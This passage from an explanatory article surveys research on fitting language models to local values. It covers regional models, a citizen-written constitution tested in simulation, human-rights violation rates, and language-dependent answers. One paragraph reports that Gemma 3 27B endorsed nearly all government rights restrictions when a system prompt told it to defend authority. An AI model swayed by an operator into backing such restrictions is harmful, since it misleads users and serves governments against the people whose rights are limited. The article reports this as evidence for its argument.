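| Russian | YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 0.010 | 0.023 to 0.081 |
| Hindi | Airavata | 0.031 | 0.032 to 0.108 |

*Average improvement in fit, from Wedgwood and colleagues.*

These figures measure how much each model improves on its own default. Jais's negative score means that asking it for a prediction made its answers slightly worse. The score doesn't mean that Jais's answers are further from Egyptians' than GPT-5.4's, because a regional model that already fitted Egyptian opinion would have little room to improve.

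Czolgowski and Iyasele compared the models' errors directly. They used Slovaks in place of Poles because the survey wave had no Polish data. Bielik had a smaller error for Slovaks than Qwen or Google's Gemma. But it also had the smallest error of the three for Americans and Chinese people, so it may simply have been better at the task. Qwen's error for China, its home country, was the largest in the study. The Singapore red-teaming challenge, which included SEA-LION, collected only replies that seemed biased, so it cannot show whether SEA-LION is less biased than the other models.

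A regional model may still be worth building for better command of a language or for independence from foreign companies. These benefits are separate from a closer fit to local values.

### A constitution that citizens help to write

When a model is fitted to survey answers, there is nobody to ask why it takes a position. Using Denmark as their example, Beltoft and colleagues propose that a country write its own constitution for a public model and keep revising it. Any citizen could propose a provision or object to one, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide on the proposals and objections. Each provision would name its source and the people who wrote it.

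The committee would give every provision one of three labels. "Settled" provisions have general agreement, and those based on human rights would get this label from the start. "Contested" provisions divide the public even after informed discussion, so the document would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's and give both equal standing. "Underdetermined" provisions leave a matter open until the model is in use, for example when two countries' laws conflict.

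A contested provision still has to affect the model's answers in some way. Under the proposal, the model could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the majority wording unless an operator chooses the minority's, or refer the matter to a person. In theory, this avoids the flattening seen in fine-tuning, because the minority view stays in the text.

The researchers tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. A run passed if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless. The process passed in at least 95 percent of runs as long as no more than 55 percent of citizens tried to insert harmful provisions. It withstood a larger share of citizens who only flooded it with false objections, though the objections delayed good proposals.

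Much of this strength comes from assuming that all the developers are honest. When three quarters or more of the citizens were acting in bad faith, the typical constitution was entirely harmless if developers held 75 percent of the seats and entirely harmful if they held 25 percent. Developers are the wrong group to assume honest about commercial bias, since they have something to sell. The simulation also gave every provision a true label of "harmful" or "harmless", which real committees don't have. Nobody has yet trained a model on a constitution written this way.

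### Should a model fit the people it serves?

These remedies raise the question of which values a model should have. One view is that they should match its users' values. Tao and colleagues point out that people write emails and posts with these models, so a model that leans toward foreign values can misrepresent them to their readers and may gradually change what they think. Beltoft and colleagues object on democratic grounds that companies design their models for use everywhere, without any one country's laws or democratic traditions in mind, so in practice they answer fully to no country.

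The opposing view is that some norms, above all human rights, should hold everywhere. The consequences of an answer often fall on someone other than the person who asked. If a husband asks whether he may hit his wife, fitting the model to his values does not help her. Local opinion is also divided. A model that adopted the majority view in Tajikistan would contradict the people there who said in the survey that wife-beating is never justified.

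Zhou and colleagues suggest that less Western models violate human rights more often, but their figures support this less well when local declarations of rights replace the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
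| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

*Percentage of survey answers that violated each document, according to LLM judges, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Making a model less Western does not necessarily make it worse on human rights overall. BLOOM, the least Western of the five, has fewer violations than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 under all three regional documents, and GPT-4 has the fewest under all four documents. Some of the violations are also debatable. The researchers disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference.

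A commitment to human rights doesn't settle every case either, because rights conflict with one another and with public safety. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven more languages. GPT-4.1 rated each response from eleven models on a scale from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

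The models accepted restrictions more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest, which many people would find reasonable. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. The differences between languages are harder to defend. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish but 4.6 in Hindi. An Indian who asks about the same government action in English and Hindi could get two different opinions. The study did not compare the answers with Indian or Chinese public opinion, so they aren't evidence that the models were adapting to local values.

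System prompts had an even larger effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to defend either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average rating differed between the two prompts by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, which mostly rejected restrictions by default, endorsed nearly all of them when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. This is a practical argument against making models adapt to whatever an operator calls local values, because the operator may be a government that wants support for its restrictions.

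### Describing norms without endorsing them

A middle position is that a model should be able to explain local norms accurately without having to adopt them. If asked about wife-beating in Tajikistan, it could report how Tajikistanis answered the survey and still describe the practice as wrong. If a newly married woman's family expects her to give up her career, it could explain how her relatives are likely to react if she refuses, without telling her whether to obey them.

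Models seem somewhat better suited to this than to role-play. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 improved more than twice as much when it predicted what people would say as when it answered as one of them. Gemini and Qwen also did better at prediction, and Claude did about equally well at both. But a model that describes norms inaccurately can mislead people with more authority than one that only gives its own opinion, and models still predict poorly on trust and politics.

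Describing local values also helps to separate advice from facts that should not vary. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference in people, so the models did well if judged by how closely they match local people. But a better reply would give the same assessment in both languages, then add what the family might think of therapy and how to raise it with them.

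In much of everyday life, a model can follow local customs without comment. Telling a guest in Indonesia to expect the host to put a present aside unopened, for example, harms nobody. The case for not simply adopting a norm is stronger when it restricts someone other than the person asking.

Some requests require the model to apply a cultural norm, not just describe it. When an employee in Jakarta asks for a message turning down extra work, the message will be either blunt or indirect, so the model has to choose for the employee or ask which they want.
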